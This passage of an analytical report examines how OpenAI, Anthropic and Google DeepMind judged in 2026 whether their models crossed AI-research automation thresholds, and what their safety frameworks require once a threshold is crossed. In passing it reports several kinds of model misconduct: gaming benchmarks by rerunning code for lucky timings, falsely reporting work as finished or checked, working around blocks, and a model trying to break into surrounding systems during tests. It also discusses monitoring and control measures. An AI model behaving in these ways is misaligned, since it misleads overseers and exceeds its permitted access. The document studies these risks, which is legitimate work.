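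OpenAI also changed how it organised the evidence. In September, it presented the five tests as a single suite. In November, it showed which results were meant to count towards the High rating. The November card has a section on how self-improvement could lead to harm, while the September card had such sections only for biological and chemical threats and for cybersecurity.

High is defined by a model's impact on researchers, but OpenAI released Astra and Sol on the same day, and its researchers had access to both. It would have been hard to separate the two models' effects using records of the whole organisation's output. Since OpenAI still rated the two differently, it must have relied heavily on tests of each model, or on close observation of how staff used each one.

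OpenAI's wording also leaves open whether an unreleased model met the High threshold before GPT-6.2 Astra did. The company called Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" that meets the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If OpenAI's researchers were using an unreleased High model in September, the intern might already have been High while the best public model was not. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that this happened.

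Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the High rating was unsurprising given the model's capabilities. He gave OpenAI credit "for admitting this rather than dodging". He thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks that came with the rating were more than nothing, but probably not enough when they were needed most.

Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) was more critical of the model itself. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he wrote that it could solve extremely hard problems but had extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He called this a "nightmare combination" when companies are automating AI research, and reported that most user feedback had been negative. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with".

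These complaints matter for the rating because even a brilliant assistant takes up a lot of a researcher's time if it misunderstands instructions. A model could therefore outscore its predecessor on OpenAI's tests and still be less useful in practice. Mowshowitz also thinks the new model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may differ from what the user intended. This could inflate OpenAI's results wherever it relies on AI to judge agents' work, as it did for its September success rates.

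Public users may have a worse experience than OpenAI's own researchers, who know the models well. Mowshowitz finds the new Astra highly useful when one can set up a problem so that it doesn't need wisdom, as a researcher does by handing over a well-defined task. Mowshowitz's description fits an intern better than a mid-career engineer, even though OpenAI rated this model High.

### The new success rates

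On November 18, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up to its September post. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

This number is much more useful than 3.1 agent-workdays because it specifies the length of the tasks, the success rate and the amount of help. But tasks of two to four hours are far shorter than the multi-day tasks in the intern definition. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also makes clear that researchers had already decided these tasks were worth giving to an agent, so the success rate on all research work of that length could be considerably lower. The choice of tasks can also hide progress, because researchers may give agents harder problems as the agents improve, which keeps the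 success rate down.

The average also combines uneven results. Agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running trained models, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Such code is a substantial part of what research engineers write, so agents were still unreliable at some of the work a human assistant would do.

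Whether a 46% success rate amounts to an engineer's help again depends on how long researchers spend directing agents and checking their work. Suppose every task would take a researcher three hours and a failed attempt produces nothing useful. At a 46% success rate, each attempt saves an average of 1.38 hours, minus the time spent on direction. The table gives the time a researcher would have to spend on direction to gain a net eight hours of work a day:

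| Direction per task | At March's 23% | At October's 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.5 hours a day | 1.8 hours a day |
| 30 minutes | 21 hours a day | 4.5 hours a day |
| 1 hour | Agents cost more time than they save | 21 hours a day |

If directing an agent takes 15 minutes per task, the increase from 23% to 46% means that agents go from taking up much of a researcher's day to being close to a useful assistant, though the researcher would still need about seven suitable tasks a day. If it takes an hour, agents are far less helpful than an assistant in both months. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because people can rescue many failed attempts, and even a failed attempt may produce useful work.

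Use of agents grew even faster than their success rate. The median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in the November figures, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models or run several agents on the same problem, so the fourfold increase in spending doesn't imply that agents helped four times as much. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

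### Whether GPT-6 Astra really fell short of High

The September rating has two plausible explanations. GPT-6 Astra may really have fallen short of High, or OpenAI's tests may have missed an impact that was already visible in how its researchers worked.

Good evidence supports the first. Astra failed about nine of the 41 debugging tasks, in an area where OpenAI expected models to become capable early. In everyday use, agents still needed human help with most of the longer tasks they completed. Even in October, when OpenAI's agents had presumably improved, they failed more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when working alone. An engineer with that record would hardly count as "highly performant", the standard that High sets for an assistant.

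Independent benchmarks give this explanation some support. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. Research engineers depend more on software skills than on advanced mathematics, so the overall score may make Astra look closer to High than it was. This evidence is indirect, because the index has no level that corresponds to High and a model that comes second in software engineering could still reach it.

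The second explanation is that the tests leave out things that matter, especially how researchers adapt over months of use. Researchers learn which tasks to delegate, run several agents at once and reorganise their work around them. At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to someone who runs four and quickly discards the failures. The decline in office hours suggests that some of this adaptation was already happening.

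But the usage records don't show that the impact had reached High either. More computing power may explain part of the increase in experiments, and agents' running time is a poor measure of their output. If agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose steadily between March and October, it was already around 40% in early September. By the same calculation as before, that might have been enough to match an assistant if directing the agents took 15 minutes per task, but not if it took an hour. OpenAI could settle the question by randomly assigning researchers' tasks to be done with or without agents, then comparing the time taken and the quality of the results.

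The first explanation therefore more likely explains the rating. Astra scored below the threshold OpenAI had set for the debugging test, and OpenAI could rate it below High without overlooking an obvious breakthrough. However, the score might have been very close to the threshold, and OpenAI's published evidence doesn't rule out that agents were already giving its researchers as much help as High requires.

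The two September claims do not contradict each other, but OpenAI applied a stricter kind of evidence to the threshold than to the goal. Swapping the two kinds of evidence might have changed both results. To meet the goal, the older models that did most of the intern's work would have had to pass a debugging test on which even Astra's 78% was too low. And if OpenAI had judged High by how heavily its researchers relied on agents, it could have made a reasonable case in September that it had already crossed the threshold.

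## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind judge whether their thresholds are crossed

Between November 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic assessed each of its leading models against its threshold for AI research and concluded each time that the model had not crossed it, but the evidence for that conclusion changed a great deal. When OpenAI rated Astra, it could still cite a debugging score below a preset level. Anthropic once had similar cutoffs, but its models had passed most of them by early 2026. It turned to staff surveys, then to estimates of how fast its models were improving, and most of all to its own experience of working with them.

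| Model | Threshold | Staff survey | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Entry-level researcher | 18 people, none of whom thought it had crossed | Benchmark scores just above the rule-out level | Not crossed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Entry-level researcher | 16 people, 5 of whom first said replacement was likely or already possible | Most benchmarks passed | Not crossed, but in a "gray zone" |
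| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Full replacement or doubled pace | 18 people, of whom 1 said yes and 4 gave a 50% chance | Capabilities rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Full replacement or doubled pace | Not part of the case | Mistakes in everyday use; no further acceleration | Not crossed |
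| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Full replacement or doubled pace | Not part of the case | Everyday use; no further acceleration | Not crossed |

### When the benchmarks ran out

Anthropic designed its research benchmarks to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. A model that scores low can't do the short tasks in a junior researcher's day, so it can't replace the researcher. A high score is only weak evidence that a model could, because the job also involves projects that last for weeks and a lot of work with colleagues.

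With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic could no longer tell from test scores alone whether a model had crossed the threshold. The model scored 0.604 on a set of small research tasks, just above the rule-out level of 0.6 that Anthropic had set. It also solved 21 of 45 hard software problems, just under the pass mark of half. Anthropic therefore surveyed 18 of its technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding agent. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Asked whether it could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher, two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold. The median respondent reported a 100% gain in productivity.

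Anthropic decided before this survey to treat the threshold as not crossed if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could automate a junior researcher and the median boost was below threefold. This rule was lenient, since eight of the 18 participants could have said yes without changing the result. But Anthropic set no rule at all for the next survey.

By February 2026, most of the benchmarks no longer helped Anthropic judge whether a model had crossed its threshold. One measures how much a model can speed up low-level code, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 427-fold with an experimental one. Whether the model passed the 40-hour mark therefore depended on the scaffold, which Anthropic could still improve.

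### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 verdict

Anthropic based the Opus 4.6 decision mainly on the judgments of 16 employees. This time it included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts. It asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

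Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It had some reason to check, because several of them had given other answers that didn't fit with the higher ones, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it recorded the result as zero out of 16. But it didn't follow up with the other eleven, so it wouldn't have found out if any of them had misread the question and answered too low.

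In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, criticised this evidence. One of the five employees had never directly answered that the model fell short, so "none of 16" was inaccurate. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low.

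The survey's framing may also have led participants to give lower answers. Anthropic told them at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the heading of the key table referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

METR's most important objection was that even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not rule out a dramatic acceleration, because AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied only on the evidence there. It agreed that the risk was very low based on its own tests and the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports of the model automating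 a dangerous field of research.

METR discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expected it to correct the "none of 16" claim.

### Mythos Preview and the doubling test

Claude Mythos Preview was the first big test of the threshold Anthropic adopted in 2026, which covers replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress. To measure pace, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It plotted its best models' scores over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. Anthropic tried three different models as the break between the two lines and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

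Most of that range is above a doubling. The estimate is shaky, because only a few models set the slope and most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview to measure it precisely. Still, Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not caused a doubling:

1. The people responsible for the gains said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI.
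2. Any acceleration before Mythos Preview would be the work of earlier models, and the effect of Mythos Preview itself was still to come.
3. Staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress.
4. Early claims of major discoveries by the model shrank on inspection. In some cases it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

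The first is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is also the hardest to support publicly because the details are sensitive. The second is correct but awkward for a threshold meant to catch a feedback loop early, because if a company can see a model's contribution only in later models, the test will always be about one generation late.

The third argument depends heavily on the assumed relationship between productivity and the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it observed, or about 40-fold. If pace grows as a power of research labour, that implies an exponent of about 0.19 (since 40^0.19 ≈ 2), and a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Under the square-root assumption, the same gain would double the pace. Both values are consistent with METR's later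 measurements of Anthropic's pace, so this argument isn't enough on its own to support the verdict.

Anthropic's main reason for the verdict was that its staff used the model every day and it did "not seem close" to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, made this judgement after talking with employees and observing their work.

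Anthropic published some of the failures that shaped this view. In one, a user asked the model whether a piece of software required messages to alternate between two speakers. The model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user told it to run a test, which settled the question. In another, the model reran identical code about 160 times hoping for a lucky speed measurement, and wrote in its notes that it was doing this.

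Yet the model could do impressive research when the problem suited it. An outside partner gave an early version an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The problem would have taken an experienced engineer an estimated several days to a week. It was well-scoped and easy to check, very close to the work OpenAI describes for a research intern. Anthropic may therefore have had a model that could do an intern's work five months before OpenAI announced its own. Anthropic could still be right that the model was far from replacing its staff.

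### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1

Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, against 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had started a feedback loop, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. Instead, both models were about equally far above it.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of a later risk report, equates 1.5 points on the index with about a month of progress. Two months would then add 3 points at the normal pace and 6 at double the pace. The margin of error on Mythos 5's score alone was about 4 points either way, so the score of one new model after two months could not show whether the pace had doubled.

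To support its judgement that the model couldn't replace researchers, Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a near-final version for mistakes, then grouped the mistakes. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. Once, while monitoring a software release, it searched for only one kind of error and reported none, while 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated.

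These examples are more informative than a survey because readers can see what went wrong. But 41 out of 886 is under 5%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its employees make comparable mistakes. To replace a researcher, the model would have to notice such errors by itself during a project that lasts weeks. METR's outside test gives more direct evidence on this. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities, but judged it "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects spanning several weeks.

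Anthropic did not run a new assessment of this kind for Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. Both were less capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic reasoned that they could not have crossed a threshold that Mythos Preview had not. This saves work, but any mistake in the Mythos Preview verdict would carry over to both models.

For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic again relied on its staff's experience and on seeing no sign of a sustained doubling caused by AI. It publishes only part of its internal measures of acceleration "for competitive reasons". It described the acceleration from AI as "short" of a doubling, whereas in June it had said "well short".

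Anthropic's confidence had dropped further by its August risk report. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the company maintained that the pace of progress had not doubled but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the drop to models having saturated the best task-based tests. Anthropic's report also covered two models that the company didn't plan to release widely, one of them somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

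Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. The company judged that the model was well below the level of its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

### Whether the new threshold changed a verdict

The 2026 change of threshold did not alter any published verdict. Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 under the old definition and Mythos Preview under the new one, and it would almost certainly have cleared Mythos Preview under the old one too. Its staff surveys allow a rough comparison. One of 18 employees thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Those five made up 28% of respondents, compared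 with five of 16, or 31%, in the first answers about Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't follow up with respondents this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers again.

The same may not be true of later models. Anthropic's case for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 concerns senior researchers and the overall pace of progress, and doesn't address whether either model could do an entry-level job. In February, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the old threshold. If one did, Anthropic didn't have to announce it, because it had changed the definition.

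### Google DeepMind's early-warning scores

Google DeepMind still relies more on preset scores. For each dangerous level in its framework, it runs early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", a score low enough that a model should reach it before reaching the dangerous level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company investigates further before deciding whether the model has reached the dangerous level. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but the company concluded after further review that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

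In its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported that the model had reached neither of the company's levels for machine learning research. It tested the model on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research engineering problems created by METR, which human experts have also attempted. On one problem, the model made a training script run in about half the time of the human reference solution, but its average across the problems was below the alert threshold.

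The advantage of this approach is that Google DeepMind commits to a score before it sees the result. Anthropic's experience suggests this advantage may not last, because a model can pass such tests long before it can do a researcher's job. The scores are also a poor match for Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which depends on whether people have already used a model to speed up AI progress. The company would need evidence from its own research teams to judge that, and would then face the problems Anthropic has had with surveys.

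### How well people judge their own productivity

The best-known reason to distrust self-reported productivity is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

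The developers therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. This correction is only illustrative, because the trial used early-2025 tools and people now have far more practice with much better ones.

METR's attempt to repeat the trial shows how hard it has become to measure how much AI speeds up developers. In early 2026 it estimated that returning developers were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result clearly differed from zero. The bigger problem was that many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some held back the tasks they expected it to help with most. Without those tasks, the trial probably understated the benefit, whereas the error in the first trial overstated it. Because the error can go in either direction,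 a company can't simply reduce every self-report by a fixed amount.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add almost nothing to the project. The median answers about value were between 1.4 and 2 times, well below the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's survey. The two surveys covered different people and tools, but METR expects answers about speed to overstate value in general. Since progress depends on valuable results, this supports Anthropic's view that a fourfold gain doesn't mean fourfold progress.

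### Outside tests of research judgement

Anthropic's staff repeatedly named the same weaknesses in its models: taste, checking results, and handling vague projects that last a week or more. Outside testers found similar weaknesses in two Anthropic models.

Anthropic reports that the partner that set Mythos Preview the unpublished problem found that the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Those faults and a tight time limit kept it from finding the fifth insight. But the researchers who created the problem still saw a significant step up in its usefulness for real research, and it sometimes tested hypotheses and fixed failures competently. Because the time limit restricted the number of experiments, the test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

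METR saw related problems in Mythos 5. According to an excerpt from METR's report that Anthropic published, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in a separate, more open-ended research task. On hard software tasks, it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR called this evaluation preliminary and thought a more confident one would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

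Both tests support Anthropic's conclusion that its models can't replace a whole research staff. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because a researcher who chooses the question and the measure of success can make up for much of a model's poor judgement, and the model may then save the researcher days of work.

### Expert judgement and its critics

There is a strong case for letting experts judge whether a model can replace human researchers. A formal test needs a clear task and a way to score it, and models do best under those conditions. Anthropic compares this to assessing biological risks, where evaluators already depend on specialists' opinions. People who have worked with a model for weeks notice things that no benchmark measures, such as whether it understands why a project matters. The published failures and the outside tests are consistent with what Anthropic's staff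 concluded.

The objection is that Anthropic has a stake in the answer. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the final decisions on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, work for the company that wanted to release the models. So does Alignment Stress Testing, the internal team that critiques the evidence first. Anthropic admits that it is "inherently difficult" to make the basis of its judgement legible to others, which makes the judgement hard for outsiders to challenge. The company has also disclosed that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own tests. It saw little danger in that case, but a misaligned model could exploit such an arrangement.

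The objection is strongest for the pace of progress, which is hard to judge from everyday experience. An engineer can tell that a model makes careless mistakes, but can't tell from that whether the whole company is moving 1.5 or 2 times as fast as it would have otherwise. The decisive evidence is private. METR, the only outside group to have examined it closely, was less sure than Anthropic and considered it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's verdict stood because, under its policy, Anthropic makes the decision.

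## What a company must do when a threshold is crossed

Among the AI research thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, only OpenAI's Critical level now explicitly requires a halt to development. The others mostly call for better security or a written risk assessment. For example, if Anthropic had decided that its mid-July models had crossed its threshold, its policy would not automatically have required it to stop building better ones.

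| Threshold for AI research | Response | Must development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Security controls that meet the company's High standard | No |
| OpenAI Critical | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard | Yes, until then |
| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (until February 2026) | A fixed security standard and a written case on misalignment | Only if Anthropic couldn't secure the model |
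| Anthropic since February 2026 | Published risk reports and safety plans | No, with one narrow exception |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | Security level 3 out of 5 (recommended) | Not automatically |
| Google DeepMind automation | Security level 4 out of 5 (recommended) | Not automatically |

### OpenAI's duties at High

When a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI must limit who can access it, isolate the systems that run it, watch security logs around the clock and have outside auditors check the arrangements. These security controls make the model harder to steal or tamper with, but they don't limit how many copies researchers run or how fast research moves.

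If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must guard against misuse before releasing it, and against misalignment before its own staff use it on a large scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that cybersecurity is the only category with this second requirement. The objection is especially strong for self-improvement, because a misaligned research assistant could plant flaws in the models it helps to build. OpenAI partly addresses this elsewhere in the framework by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for models rated High in any category.

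In practice, a High rating for self-improvement may require OpenAI to do almost nothing new. Since February 2026, the company has released models that it treats as High in cybersecurity, and those models already need the same security controls. The November rating of GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gave OpenAI little reason to delay the model's launch.

### The halt at Critical

When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another rule requires the safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues, so OpenAI can't resume training with only a written plan. Neither rule sets a minimum length for the pause. If OpenAI specified the standard and put the safeguards in place before a model reached Critical, the model could cross the threshold without any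 halt.

The framework's sample safeguards are all for High, and many would be hard to adapt to self-improvement. A company can train a model to refuse a stranger's request for help with a biological weapon, but refusals are of little use in AI research, where the company itself is the user who wants the dangerous capability. The remaining options include closer monitoring, human approval at more steps and a deliberately slower pace, all of which would reduce the speed gains the company hoped for.

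The phrase "further development" is also ambiguous. If OpenAI had a superhuman research agent, it could stop training that agent but keep using it to design the next model, which would allow the acceleration that the threshold is meant to prevent. One heading in the framework refers to safeguards "before internal use and further development", which suggests that OpenAI intended to cover both, but the instruction to halt mentions only development.

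### Who decides, and what rivals can change

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on ratings, safeguards and any remaining risk, and no one outside the company has a vote. The Safety Advisory Group advises, but the leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can act without it. The main check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions, and the board can reverse them or order a different course. Employees can request a summary of the test results and report suspected violations.

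For self-improvement, this means the chief executive who wants an automated researcher by March 2028 also decides whether OpenAI has to stop building it. The staff who prepare the evidence have less power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded their group, the preparedness team, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

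The marginal risk clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements when a rival lacks comparable safeguards. The clause wouldn't cancel the halt, but could make it shorter, because OpenAI could specify a lower standard more quickly.

The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards applies better to misuse than to self-improvement. A second source of a dangerous capability may add little risk if criminals can already get it from another company, but when one company is recklessly accelerating its research, a second company that joins in makes the race worse. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, which should be a hard condition to meet for self-improvement. OpenAI would also have to confirm that a rival had automated its research, which would be hard if the rival had done so in private.

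Rivals can also influence the decision through the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary review. Whenever the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this as a change in requirements.

### Whether the promised rewrite has changed the rules

Version 2's halt requirement still applies. OpenAI promised in August to rewrite the framework, but in November it still used version 2's High level to rate self-improvement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had suggested that the real test would be whether the next version made the summer's emergency safeguards permanent.

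OpenAI has changed its practices more than its thresholds. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models that can use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September OpenAI added that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a leading model. It wants these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, but calls that an aspiration for now.

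These practices also apply below Critical, so they cover more models than the halt does. But the monitoring rule depends on how capable a model is and whether it can use tools, not on how much it speeds up research, so a company could comply with the rule while its research moved five times as fast.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on complying with California and EU law, allows the company to approve continued development of a model if it finds the remaining risk acceptable and justifies that finding in writing. According to the framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company couldn't rule it out. OpenAI did this for Astra's cybersecurity abilities in August. In September it rated the same model below High for self-improvement, although Astra may have missed the threshold on the debugging test by a single bug.

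### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic had two main duties if a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. It had to protect the model against theft by attackers such as organised criminals, and write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. If Anthropic could not meet the security standard, even with temporary measures that gave the same assurance, it had to pause training of any model at least as capable. The policy also had an exception, similar to OpenAI's, for cases where rivals were reckless.

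Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first condition might never hold in a close race.

Anthropic worries that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The best reply is that a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is inconvenient, and competition is the most predictable reason it would be. A company that drops the promise because of competition has shown how far others could rely on it.

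OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly tests Anthropic's reasoning. OpenAI paused major training twice while its rivals continued, and still released some of the world's strongest models that autumn. A leading company can evidently pause briefly and stay competitive. But the two pauses lasted about two weeks or less, so they are little evidence of whether OpenAI could stay competitive if it stopped for several months, or whether stopping for that long would make the field as a whole any safer.

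The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic pointed to its 186-page risk report and said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic told Axios that those safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On this view, a company can keep building more capable models as long as it judges its protections adequate. Anthropic may be right about its safeguards, but this is again mostly the company's own judgement.

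### Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Google DeepMind responds mainly with security when a model crosses one of its research thresholds. It uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and recommends level 3 for the acceleration threshold and level 4 for the automation threshold. Roughly speaking, level 3 should stop organised criminals and malicious insiders, while level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers. The company worries that anyone who stole such a model could use it to build more powerful ones.

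Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case before any large-scale internal use of a model above either threshold. This review addresses the danger more directly than security does, since a company can accelerate its own research even if nothing is stolen. Google DeepMind describes its security levels as recommendations and argues that they do much less good if other developers don't adopt them.

METR notes that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish policies like these. They also made a broader promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

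### Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI has applied a Critical threshold only once, to Astra's cybersecurity abilities. That case is the best available guide to how the company might respond if a model crossed the Critical threshold for self-improvement.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements but let work that met them continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown in development that the framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt" for a confirmed Critical model.

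Some Astra training and testing met the requirements by August 18, but a significant amount was still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, had also been on hold since the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI restarted it on August 28.

OpenAI gave Astra its formal Critical rating on September 1, four days after the restart. By then it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. It announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and released it first to selected organisations. The wider rollout had begun by September 8, according to The Rundown AI. The first release came 27 days after the first warning and two days after the Critical rating.

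The rating therefore did not cause a halt. This is partly to OpenAI's credit, because the company acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. Strong evidence followed when Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. But by the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it could treat the duty to halt as already satisfied.

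The safeguards covered two dangers, people misusing Astra and Astra acting without authorisation:

- For misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, tightened the rules for higher-risk accounts and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.
- For unauthorised actions, it isolated the training environment from the internet, monitored Astra's reasoning and actions, and built a system to stop suspicious activity automatically.

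In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if someone made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried in 56% of trials to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did.

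OpenAI concluded from this evidence that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the standard in its framework. The framework has no numerical cutoff for that standard. Outsiders can see that Astra did better than its predecessor, but they can't tell how much worse the results would have had to be for OpenAI to delay longer.

The commercial effect was modest. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was some weeks late because everything had paused after the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI then took extra time over safety. The monitoring was a more lasting burden, using roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

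A similar process would work less well for self-improvement. OpenAI had 25 days between the first warning and the Critical rating to gather evidence, and Astra's abilities stayed roughly the same during that time. At the fivefold pace that defines Critical self-improvement, the company would make as much progress in 25 days as it would in about 125 days at the 2024 rate, which is nearly a whole generation of models. To keep the problem from growing while it looked for safeguards, it would have to stop most of its research rather than only its work on one model.

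### Where Astra's computing power went

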